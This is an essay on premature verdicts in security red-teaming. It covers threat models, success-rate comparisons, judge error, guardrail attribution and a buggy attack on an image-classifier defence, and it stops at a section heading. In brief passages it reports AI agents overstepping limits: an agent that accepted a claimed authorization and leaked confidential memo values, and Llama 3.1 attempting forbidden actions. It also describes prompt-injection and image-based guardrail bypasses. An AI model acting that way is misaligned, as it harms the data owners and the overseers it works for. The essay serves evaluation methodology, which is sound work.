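# Premature closure in security red-teaming: checking whether a defence was wrongly declared broken or an attack wrongly declared dead

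## What a red team's verdict claims, and when it comes too early

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. In the official US definition (*red team*, in the glossary of the national standards institute, NIST), the team's job is to show what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders. The term is broader in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any structured testing, often with adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

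A red-team exercise usually ends with one of two verdicts: the defence is broken, or the attack no longer works and the defence holds. Either verdict can be wrong, and either can come too early, before the team has ruled out other explanations of what it saw. Medical researchers call this second fault premature closure and have studied it a fair amount.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company runs an email assistant built on a language model and hires a red team of three testers to try to make it leak a customer's address.

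A defence, or control, is a measure meant to stop, detect or limit an attack. One example is Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so the model reads the request last. It guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will process.

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. For the email assistant, it might say that the attacker wants one customer's address, knows which defence is in place, has no access to the model's internals, and can send a hundred emails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: complete knowledge of the model, a view of its output scores, and a view of its final output only. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the threat model for jailbreaking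 (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) by a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions on the attack. Until someone specifies the threat model, "broken" and "holds" have no definite meaning, and two teams can reach opposite verdicts without contradicting each other.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, but this does little good when the attacker presents the malicious task as a step that the request requires. Nasr and colleagues saw a fixed set of older attacks succeed as rarely as 1% of the time against this defence, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

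The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, on which a judge scores the attack as succeeding. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. The per-attempt and per-goal rates can differ widely. If a team has ten goals, tries each one a hundred times and succeeds once on each, its success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks. One drew 392 responses for each goal, kept the most promising, and scored 89%. The other drew one response per goal and scored 31%. But even if each try has only a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two scores measured different things, so they couldn't show which attack was better.

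Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, still labels correctly under attack. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but only 400 after an attacker alters the pixels, its robust accuracy against that attack is 40%. A stronger attack may lower that figure, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best attacker the threat model allows.

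### Four outcomes and what they cost

The defence is either broken or not, under the agreed threat model, and the verdict either matches or doesn't.

| | Verdict: "broken" | Verdict: "holds" |
|---|---|---|
| The defence is broken | Right: the owner repairs or replaces it | Wrong "holds" verdict: a weak defence goes into service |
| The defence is not broken | Wrong "broken" verdict: the owner discards a useful defence | Right: the owner keeps it |

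A wrong "holds" verdict causes harm when people rely on it. The company in the example might trust its filter enough to let the assistant read every mailbox instead of one. Real attackers can then spend as long as they like attacking a defence that the testers stopped testing after a week.

The harm from a wrong "broken" verdict is harder to see, because nobody counts the attacks that a discarded defence would have stopped. The replacement may be worse, or there may be none. This mistake seems especially easy to make with partial defences. A control that makes attacks ten times as expensive is worth having, but a team that beats it once with an enormous budget may still report it as broken.

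"Broken" is the safer verdict in one respect, because it needs only one working attack, whereas "holds" is a claim about every attack that the threat model permits. But the attack supports that verdict only if it kept to the threat model, really succeeded, and was run against the real defence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also calculates that for harms above a certain frequency, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size outweighs a single reproduced failure. For rare harms, a clean result is much weaker evidence.

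Refusing to give any verdict also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A red team faces a small version of this dilemma. It has to stop testing at some point, and what matters is which possibilities it has checked by then.

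### Premature closure in medicine

The best-known study here is *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005). It covers 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists, identified through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records for each case and interviewed the clinicians where they could.

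The researchers sorted the causes into three categories: no-fault, system-related (bad procedures, poor teamwork, poor communication) and cognitive. Seven cases involved only no-fault errors. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 system-related or cognitive factors, or 5.9 per case. System-related factors contributed to 65% of the errors and cognitive factors to 74%, so the two often occurred together. Lack of knowledge was uncommon. The most common cognitive problems were in putting the information together. The most common single cause was premature closure, which the researchers define as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis.

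Mandell's *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of a woman with a long history of migraine who comes in with a severe headache. The doctor assumes it is another migraine and misses a new bleed around her brain. The first guess was reasonable, but the doctor was wrong to stop collecting data after making it. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3* (2025), a teaching text on diagnostic reasoning, describes this error as treating a working diagnosis as a final one.

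Mandell also describes a variant in which later clinicians accept the working diagnosis without looking at the data themselves. Electronic records make this worse, because a diagnosis first listed as "probable" passes from note to note until everyone treats it as established. Security papers can likewise repeat a claim such as "this defence has been broken" from earlier related-work sections without anyone rerunning the attack.

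In medicine, Mandell recommends pausing after the first diagnosis to ask what else it could be, what the most dangerous possibilities are, and whether any evidence conflicts with it. UCSF CODEX recommends second opinions specifically to counter premature closure, but expects checklists, time-outs, second opinions and similar tools to bring "modest improvements in diagnostic accuracy".

### Premature verdicts that turn out right

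All of Graber's cases were errors, so they can't show how often doctors close early and are still right. For example, most severe headaches in people with migraine are presumably migraines, so a doctor who never considers a bleed will usually be correct.

The same distinction applies to red teams. A verdict is wrong if it doesn't match the state of the defence. It is premature if the team gave it while live alternatives were still untested. A live alternative is one that would explain the results about as well as the verdict does and that the team had the means to test. Suppose a team runs old attack scripts for an afternoon, sees none succeed and reports that the defence holds. Over the next year, much stronger attackers also try and fail. The verdict was right but premature, because the team couldn't tell that afternoon whether the defence was strong or the attacks were weak. A verdict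 can also be wrong without being premature, as when a team tests everything that anyone knew to test and the defence later falls to a newly invented technique.

*Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* used software to look for signs of certain biases in how pathologists worked through a series of cases. The software found at least one bias in 51.2% of the cases they got wrong and 21.0% of those they got right. On average, about 13 cases showed a bias, and 2 of those still ended in the right diagnosis. About 18 showed none, and 10 of those ended in a wrong one. A sloppy process does predict error, but not well enough to infer the process from the outcome, or the outcome from the process, with any confidence.

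*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two penetration-testing agents, programs that test computers' security by trying to break in. The newer agent completed every attack chain, including two that the older one never finished, so a "holds" verdict based on the older agent would have been wrong for those two. In the failed runs that could be inspected directly, the transcript often seemed to contain evidence of a way to continue the attack that the agent hadn't used. A "holds" verdict based on such a transcript is premature, whether or not a later attacker succeeds.

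*GreyZone* (2026) describes two cases in which an early verdict would have been wrong. In one application, Clawith, an AI agent rejected the attacker's request but then accepted a claimed authorization and contacted a second agent as instructed, and confidential memo values ended up where they should not have been. A tester who stopped at the refusal would have missed this. In the other, Letta Code, the application's diagnostic feedback helped the attacker refine its request, but the credential it wanted never appeared in a reply, so a tester who counted the feedback as a success would have wrongly declared the defence broken.

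### The hindsight objection

A serious objection to claims of premature closure is that people may see it only when they already know that things went badly.

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight case workups each and tick, from a list, which cognitive biases were present. When the outcome implied a correct diagnosis, as it did in half of the cases, the physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case. When it implied an incorrect one, they reported 3.45. They also barely agreed on which biases were present, with an agreement statistic for individual biases between 0.000 and 0.044. The physicians came from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine and had a special interest in the subject. However, the cases were deliberately ambiguous, and clearer ones might have produced more agreement.

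This weakens the Graber result somewhat. Everyone who reviewed those 100 cases knew that each had ended in error, and *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that such reviewers will overrate how likely the correct diagnosis looked at the time. The sample is also limited. A commentary on PSNet, a US patient-safety site, notes that studies based on autopsies give an incomplete account of diagnostic errors. So "the most common single cause" is best read as the cause that reviewers who knew the outcome named most often, in errors that had come to light.

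For red-teaming the danger is obvious enough. Once somebody has published a working attack, the attack looks easy, and the team that said "holds" looks careless. A few precautions follow from the experiment:

- Give the reviewer the record as it stood on the day of the verdict, and withhold what happened afterwards. In a small field this is often impossible, since everyone has heard which defences fell.
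- Ask whether the team ran a particular test, which the logs can answer. Whether the team was "biased" is the sort of question on which Zwaan's physicians could not agree.
- Review some verdicts that held up alongside those that failed. Otherwise there is no way to know whether the fault is any rarer among the good ones.

The precautions don't completely remove hindsight bias. Someone still has to decide which alternatives were plausible at the time, and the one that turned out to be true can seem to have been obvious all along. The best protection is to list the plausible alternatives before testing starts.

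### Rival explanations to exclude before closing

Six explanations belong on almost any such list. Three of them can produce an apparent break in a defence that is actually sound:

- The attack went outside its limits. It used access, knowledge, changes to the input or a number of tries that the threat model doesn't allow. If the email assistant's attacker gets a hundred emails, a success on the ten-thousandth does not break the defence under that threat model.
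- The scoring was faulty, and the judge counted as successes some responses that gave the attacker nothing.
- The team attacked the wrong version of the defence: an old release, a copy rebuilt from a description with a part missing, or the real product with the control switched off by a configuration error.

The other three can produce a run of failures against a defence that is actually weak:

- The attack was weak. It may have been a fixed list of old prompts, or a general method that nobody had adapted to this defence.
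- The attack code was faulty. A bug can make a good attack fail everywhere, and the output will look just like the output of a strong defence. If the same code also fails against a system with no defence at all, the team has learned nothing about the defence.
- The team made too few attempts. An attack that works once in a hundred independent tries will fail fifty times in a row about 60% of the time.

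Confirming a version number takes minutes, while designing a proper adaptive attack can take weeks, so a team should start with the quick checks. Mandell's question about evidence at odds with the working answer helps to find explanations that are not on the list. A single odd success in a log of failures, for example, may point to one. Several of the six explanations may also be true at once. The errors that Graber and colleagues traced to system-related or cognitive factors had nearly six such factors each, so a team that fixes a bug in its attack code should still ask whether the attack was strong enough and whether it was tried often enough.

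## Splitting a dispute into claims that can be judged one by one

Two people can disagree about whether a defence works and both be right if they have different claims in mind. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard, a guardrail (a separate program that screens requests before they reach a language model). WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text. When the researchers sent the same words as pictures, it blocked none, because it reads only text. A seller thinking of typed requests could fairly say that WildGuard works, and a red team that used pictures could fairly say that it defeated WildGuard.

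Suppose the company with the email assistant buys a filter that reads each incoming message and discards any that seems to contain instructions aimed at the assistant. The seller says that the filter works. The red team gets one malicious email past it and announces that filters like this can't work. When the company asks both sides what they mean, it gets six claims:

- (a) The filter lets through under 1% of published attack strings.
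- (b) The filter stops an attacker who knows how it works and has 100 tries.
- (c) Attackers compromise the assistant less often with the filter than without it.
- (d) The filter does the work, and the model behind it does not.
- (e) The filter blocks under 1% of honest mail.
- (f) No filter of this kind can work.

The seller makes claims (a) to (e), and the red team makes (f). Evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, a filter that threw away all incoming mail would make (a) to (d) true but would still be useless, because (e) would be false.

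### What a claim has to state

None of the six is ready to test yet. Claim (b), for example, leaves out what the attacker is after and what counts as stopping the attack. A testable claim states six things:

- The asset that the defence protects. Here it is customers' addresses, so an attacker who only gets the assistant to write a rude reply has not succeeded.
- The attacker's access and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.
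- The budget, which may cover tries, time, computing power, or how much of an input the attacker may change.
- The success criterion. The attacker might have to obtain a real address, or only to get a message past the filter.
- The version tested, with its settings. The seller may update the filter every week.
- Whether the claim covers one component or the whole system. If the filter misses a malicious email and the assistant ignores the instructions in it, the filter has failed and the system has held.

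Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the seller says only that the filter is "robust", the seller can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and the red team can count any success, including one by an attacker who edits the filter's code. Vague conditions have the same effect. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the example of "a sufficiently motivated attacker", a condition that nobody can convincingly show was met.

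An attack outside the stated limits can still be worth reporting. Suppose researchers claim that their defence withstands image changes with a total size of 1.5 or less, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker might fool the classifier under a different limit, such as changing no pixel by more than 0.1. Carlini and colleagues don't count such an attack as a break, but they call it important and useful, since it may show that the defence has little practical value.

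With the blanks filled in, claim (b) might read: "With version 2.3 of the filter running at its default settings in front of the assistant, no outsider can obtain a customer's address by email. The outsider knows the filter's design, cannot see its scores, and may send up to 100 emails." The seller may object to this wording, but both sides can test it.

### Which claims one counterexample refutes

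A valid counterexample is one that keeps to the claim's stated limits. How much damage it does depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Evidence that supports it | Effect of one valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| An attack exists | One success within the limits, which others can repeat | A failed attempt does not refute it |
| No attack within the limits succeeds | A proof, or the failure of strong attacks designed for this defence | One success refutes it |
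| An attack succeeds at a given rate | A sample of goals and tries, with a rule for counting successes | None, unless the claimed rate is 0% or 100% |
| The defence adds protection over none | Attacks on the system with and without the defence | None, since the claim concerns the overall rate |
| This component is what protects | A count of what each component stopped, and tests with components removed | None, unless the claim is that the component stops everything |
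| Defence A beats defence B | The strongest available attacks on both, under one threat model | None, unless A is supposed to win on every input |
| No defence of this kind can work | An argument that covers every defence of the kind | One working defence refutes it, if someone can show that it works |

If the red team's one malicious email led the assistant to reveal an address, within the limits, it refutes (b) as written above. It is only weak evidence about (a), (c) and (e), which are about rates. The seller could say that (b) meant "stops nearly every such attacker". That would be a legitimate but new claim, and it would need a number for "nearly every" and a sample of attackers, each with 100 tries.

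Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof", which requires no success rate. They criticise teams that go on to compare rates.

### When success rates can be compared

An attack's success rate estimates a quantity that nobody observes directly. Chouldechova and colleagues define this quantity as the probability that the attack achieves a goal drawn from some population of goals, under stated conditions. Two rates support a comparison if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each measured rate is a sound estimate of its own probability. They call the first requirement conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

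Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response has the same flaw. The researchers then tested how much repetition achieves by itself. They took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and gave them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, drawing 50 responses to each with the model's randomness set unusually high. For 83% of the prompts, the judge scored at least one response as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88%, give or take 4 points, with about 50 tries per prompt. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak's technique may have added very little. Anyone who reports an attack's success rate over many tries should also report the rate for the same number of tries with the unaltered prompt.

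Measurement validity can fail because of what the prompts ask for. Those 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without harming anyone. The researchers found that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. A high "attack success rate" on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

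It can also fail because of the judge. Let *α* be the true probability of success, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In one of the researchers' examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured attack success rates are nevertheless 46% for one system and 60% for the other. It follows that the judge recognises 76% of successes on the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes, while on the second it recognises 90% and miscounts 30%. The systems are equally safe, so the whole difference in measured rates comes from the judge's errors. The researchers therefore recommend reporting these errors separately for each system and each attack.

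Claims (a) and (e) are easier in this respect, because the filter's log records whether it blocked a message. The hard part is choosing the messages. For (a), the seller has to name the list of published strings and show that they work on an assistant with no filter. Otherwise the score would include blocked strings that were already harmless. Even a perfect score would cover only the strings on that list, so it would not settle (b).

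For (e), the company needs a sample of its own incoming mail, and someone has to confirm that the messages counted as honest really are. The result depends heavily on the sample. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen for a benchmark because they look suspicious. With the same filter, a law firm that corresponds about fraud might have a much larger share of its honest mail blocked than a florist would.

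### Whether the defence adds protection

Testing claim (c) requires attacking the assistant with the filter on and with it off, keeping everything else unchanged. The result may depend on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth, a defence that rewrites a request in several ways and takes a majority vote over the answers. On one model, it cut the success rate of requests disguised as a code-completion exercise from 57% to 2%. When the same kinds of request were disguised as formal logic, the rate fell only from 39% to 30%. The claim that SemanticSmooth adds protection is therefore true for the first disguise but much more doubtful for the second.

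The tester also has to give the defence only the information it would have in real use. ECSO, a defence for models that accept images, asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. If so, it has the model answer again using a written description of the image. Zhang and colleagues first let ECSO read the plain request the attacker had disguised. Attack success fell by 8 to 38 percentage points compared with no defence, and three of the four results were statistically significant. When they gave ECSO the disguised request, which is all a real defender receives, the four changes were −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, none significant. So a test of the mail filter should use the email as it arrives, without a note on what the attacker wants.

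Sending identical emails in both conditions measures the filter only against attackers who don't react to it. If the company expects attackers to adapt, it should give the team the same budget in each condition and let the team design the best attack it can for each. The filter may add a lot of protection against identical emails and almost none against attacks designed with the filter in mind.

Even with a good result on (c), the company needs the evidence for (e) to decide whether to keep the filter. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are rare and do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable. Zhang and colleagues found that, on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

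### Which component does the work

A system with a guardrail can refuse a harmful request in at least two ways. The guardrail can block it, or the model can decline it because of its training. Published safety figures usually combine the two, and readers credit the guardrail for both. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them.

The researchers placed WildGuard in front of two models with public weights, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and used 100 harmful requests in each condition. When WildGuard judged a request unsafe, it returned a fixed refusal sentence and the model never saw the request. Otherwise it passed the request on unchanged, so each refusal came from either WildGuard or the model. The researchers counted WildGuard's blocks by searching for exact copies of the fixed sentence, and used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining responses. WildGuard's share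 of the refusals is the number of its blocks divided by the total number of refusals.

| What WildGuard read | WildGuard's blocks | The model's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder sentence, with the harmful request in a picture | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

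Attackers can create the first two conditions at will. The third can arise only in a test, because a real attacker doesn't attach an undisguised copy. The researchers traced it to test code that stores the prompt in a single field and so can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. They found a similar hazard in other released code, but couldn't show that it had inflated any published figure other than their own.

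The researchers thought of this analysis only after collecting the first data, and readers might suspect them of looking for a striking pattern. So they registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, where the predictions held. The exact percentages come from one guardrail, two models and two disguises, so other systems may well produce different ones. The 0% was inevitable because WildGuard cannot receive pictures.

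A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the share shows which component issued the refusals, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. WildGuard checks each request before the model does, so its share includes requests the model would have refused anyway. On InternVL3 with the code disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 requests, but attack success was only 9 percentage points lower than with no guardrail (48% against 57%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Presumably most of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the reduction ranged from 9 to 20 points.

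The image tests show why "the system is safe" and "the guardrail makes it safe" need separate evidence. When a text-only guardrail was placed in front of InternVL3, 91 of 100 requests were refused, but InternVL3 itself made all 91 refusals. With a guardrail that also reads images, all 100 were refused, 99 of them by the guardrail. Pixtral answers such requests much more readily, and 60% of attacks on it succeeded with no guardrail. Two text-only guardrails left that rate at 59% and 61%, while the one that reads images cut it to 2%. If a company had credited a text-only guardrail with InternVL3's refusals and then moved it to Pixtral, the guardrail would have added practically no protection against image attacks.

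People can also make the opposite mistake, judging a model better behaved than it is because they looked only at outcomes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test condition in which Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions 82% of the time, but only 41% took effect, because outside controls stopped the rest.

For claim (d), the company should first log whether the filter or the model stopped each attack. It should also run the filter in front of a more obedient model, and run the original model with no filter. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a related design, with one fixed agent and interchangeable guardrails. It counts an unsafe episode as a bypass if the guardrail never intervenes, whatever the agent does next.

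If the filter and the model each stop the same attacks, removing either one will not let any of those attacks through. The seller could then truthfully say that the filter blocked every attack, and the red team that the assistant would have been just as safe without it. The wording of claim (d) has to make clear whether "does the work" means that the filter blocks attacks or that the assistant would be less safe without it.

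Even experts can misjudge which part of a defence makes it work when they guess from its design. Zhang and colleagues tested which stage of ECSO produced its large benefit when it could read the plain request. They predicted the stage that decides whether an answer is harmful, but giving the plain request to that stage alone made no significant difference in any of four conditions. Giving it to the stage that writes the replacement answer cut attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two conditions where the total effect was large. The defence was answering a plain request in place of the disguised one, not detecting attacks better.

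### Whether one defence beats another

A rival seller may later offer the company a filter that is supposedly better. Carlini and colleagues warn against reporting that defence A does better against attack X while B does better against attack Y, especially if one of the attacks is weak. They recommend recording, for each input, whether any attack succeeds against A and whether any succeeds against B, then comparing the totals. Both defences have to be tested under the same threat model. If later work has reduced a defence's accuracy under attack from 99% to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

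The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. To tell which model resisted the jailbreak better, someone would first have to check which judge was right about the responses.

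### Claims that observation cannot refute

Claim (f) differs from the others because it covers filters that nobody has built yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that no observation can refute similar claims, which say that a measure is necessary for security. He takes "secure" to mean that no bad outcome will ever happen. Refuting such a claim would require finding a secure system without the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, because one that has survived so far may fall tomorrow. By contrast, one successful attack on a system that has the measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient.

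Herley thinks this makes the list of recommended measures grow and never shrink, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but nothing can justify removing one. His main example is passwords. Using a different random password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from affecting the others. If the rule is treated as necessary, someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

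Weaker claims, such as "this measure improves security", aren't much easier to refute. If people who use the measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't, its supporters can reply that it may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. They can also reply that attackers may have found an easier route for now, or that the attack may be so rare that a fair test would need millions of users over several years. Because any of these may be true, Herley asks supporters to state in advance when the measure should make a visible difference, and to give it up if it makes none.

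Without such conditions, even small questions stay unresolved. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016), a set of slides, describes a 2009 dispute about whether websites should hide passwords as people type them. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding them, and a week later wrote that he had probably been wrong.

The logic seems sound, given Herley's definition of security. But his definition has no time limit or threat model, and many red-teaming claims have both. Herley accepts that if people replace "secure" with a list of specific goals, observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary to meet them. For example, an assistant that met every goal without a filter would show that the filter wasn't necessary to meet them. Observation still can't show that each of the goals was necessary for avoiding harm.

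A red team also doesn't have to wait for attacks, unlike the people in Herley's examples. It can switch off the main defence to see whether the backup works, which deals with the lifeboat example, and it can launch a rare attack as often as it likes, which deals with the example of millions of users. The reply about attackers is harder to answer, because a team that fails may have missed a better route.

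Carlini and colleagues describe methods that prove, for a specific set of inputs, that no change below a certain size will fool a classifier. One such proof would refute the claim that no classifier can withstand changes that small on those inputs. Herley notes that every proof about security rests on assumptions about what attackers can do. A threat model at least states those assumptions openly, so people can dispute them.

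*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper held for science and Imre Lakatos for mathematics. This works well for claims that a defence is sufficient, but it works for claims that something is necessary only after someone has described what would count as a counterexample.

The title of *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) has the form that worries Herley. Part of the paper's argument is that training a robot's model to behave safely leaves nothing outside the model to stop a dangerous action when the model fails. That is a good reason to want a guardrail, but ten years of safe operation without one wouldn't refute the title, because the robot might have been lucky. A refutable version would be that, in a particular kind of warehouse, robots without guardrails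 will have more collisions per thousand hours than robots with them.

The red team's claim (f) has the same problem in reverse, since it amounts to saying that relying on such a filter guarantees failure. If a filter survived for five years, the team could always reply that nobody good enough had tried. To make the claim testable, the team has to define "of this kind" and "work" and commit to an attack. It could say, for example, "Give us any filter that reads only the text of an email and blocks under 1% of honest mail, and we will obtain a customer's address within 100 tries." A single filter that the team failed to beat on those terms would refute that version of the claim.

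A list of defeated filters would support (f) to some extent, but mainly for filters similar to those on the list. To support it for the whole class, the team needs a reason why every member must fail. There is such a reason for WildGuard's failure with pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that two text-only guardrails blocked none of 300 requests sent as pictures, whether harmful or harmless, because the pictures never reached them. No amount of training would let a guardrail built that way tell harmful pictures from harmless ones. This argument doesn't cover a system that extracts the text from pictures first. For the mail filter, the team would need a comparable reason, perhaps that the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction from one sender and an attack from another, so no filter can separate them by reading the text alone.

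## Checking a verdict that the defence is broken

Suppose the red team reports that it has beaten version 2.3 of the mail filter and obtained a customer's address. A single success within the limits would refute claim (b), so the company has to find out whether it really has one. Six checks will usually tell it:

1. Rerun the attack on the defender's own version of the defence. The seller supplies the filter with the settings it stands behind, and the company confirms that this copy handles ordinary mail as advertised before anyone attacks it.
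2. Confirm from saved outputs that the attack stayed within the stated limits. The company can count the emails in its mail server's log instead of trusting a counter in the attack program.
3. Confirm that the attack used only the access that the threat model grants. The easiest way is to run it from an outside account that cannot see the filter's scores.
4. Run the attack with the defence switched off, and run the defended system with no attack. If the assistant also gives out the address when someone simply asks for it, the attack deserves no credit.
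5. Repeat the attack, because both the attack and the system may behave randomly.
6. Have someone else score the saved outputs with separate code.

The first three checks determine whether the attack counts against the claim. The others measure how well the attack works, which is of little use if it broke the rules.

In 2024 a team of experienced researchers missed the second check. One of them was Nicholas Carlini, who had led the 2019 advice on evaluating defences. Both sides of the resulting dispute published accounts, so readers can follow the mistake from start to finish.

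### How the defence works

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a way to make image classifiers resist small malicious changes to an image. In the usual threat model for such work, the attacker knows the classifier completely and can change every pixel, but can't change any colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 (written L∞ = 8/255).

The defence has three parts. First, the classifier receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes in contrast and colour. An attacker has to find a change to the picture that works on all these versions.

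Second, the defence uses the classifier's intermediate layers. A neural network processes a picture in a series of layers, and normally only the last one determines the label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. When an attack made the last layer label a dog as a car, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still labelled it a dog.

Third, a procedure called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. Each layer gives every class a score. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so a layer with unusually large numbers can't outweigh the rest. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any layer gave it. Finally, it takes the third-highest remaining score for each class and chooses the class with the largest one. An attacker who pushes a single layer's score very high gains almost nothing. The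 idea comes from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

The researchers call the result a self-ensemble. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, in its setting for randomized classifiers. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in 10 categories, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The best earlier result on CIFAR-100 was about 43%. The new result was more striking because this classifier, unlike the earlier ones, hadn't trained on attacked images.

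They also noticed that attacks on their classifier changed pictures in ways people could recognise. A picture altered so that the classifier would label it a mountain began to look a little like one. They hypothesised that a classifier with this property will generally be robust.

### The attack and its bug

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that they had cut the defence's robust accuracy from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10. (This is not the Zhang who led the guardrail study.) A defence with gradient masking misleads attacks that search by following the model's gradients, but the weakness remains. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered the possibility of gradient masking and thought it very unlikely.

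In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes writing his own version of the attack, with code that tracked the size of every change. He couldn't get consistent results. He then read the red team's code, which was in a private repository, and found the reason.

The attack used projected gradient descent, a standard search method that repeats two steps. It moves each pixel a little in the direction that should increase the classifier's error, then brings any pixel that has moved too far back to within 8 of its value in a reference picture. The red team ran this search for up to 20 rounds, starting each round from the previous round's output. That was legitimate, but the red team mistakenly used the previous output as the reference picture too.

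For a pixel with a brightness of 60, the limit allows any value from 52 to 68. The first round of the attack could move the pixel to 68. The second round measured its limit from 68, so it could move the pixel to 76, and the third could move it to 84. After 20 rounds the pixel could reach 220, which is 160 above its original value. A correct attack could also start its second round at 68, but it would have to keep the pixel between 52 and 68 in every round.

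When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8 after the first round, as it should have been. It was about 15.8 after the second, 23.6 after the third and 30.5 after the fourth. In one of his published examples it reached 83, and the noise is obvious in the picture.

A change of 128 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. An attacker allowed to make larger changes can defeat every possible classifier, including a person, so the near-zero accuracy was weak evidence about this defence.

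The bug was easy to overlook because the code enforced a limit of 8 in each round, so anyone who read only the inner part of the program would have found it correct. An automatic check could also have missed the error if it had used the same reference picture as the attack.

In the corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the red team fixed the problem by splitting the work between two scripts. The first generates and saves the attacked images. The second loads them, compares them with the untouched originals and scores the classifier on the attacked images. The second script doesn't depend on what the first treated as the original, so it would have caught this bug within minutes. It could still miss a mistake that both scripts share, such as a faulty copy of the defence. To catch that, someone outside the team has to write the second script, or at least obtain the defence separately.

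Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior member of the team, apologised publicly two days later.

### What the corrected attack found

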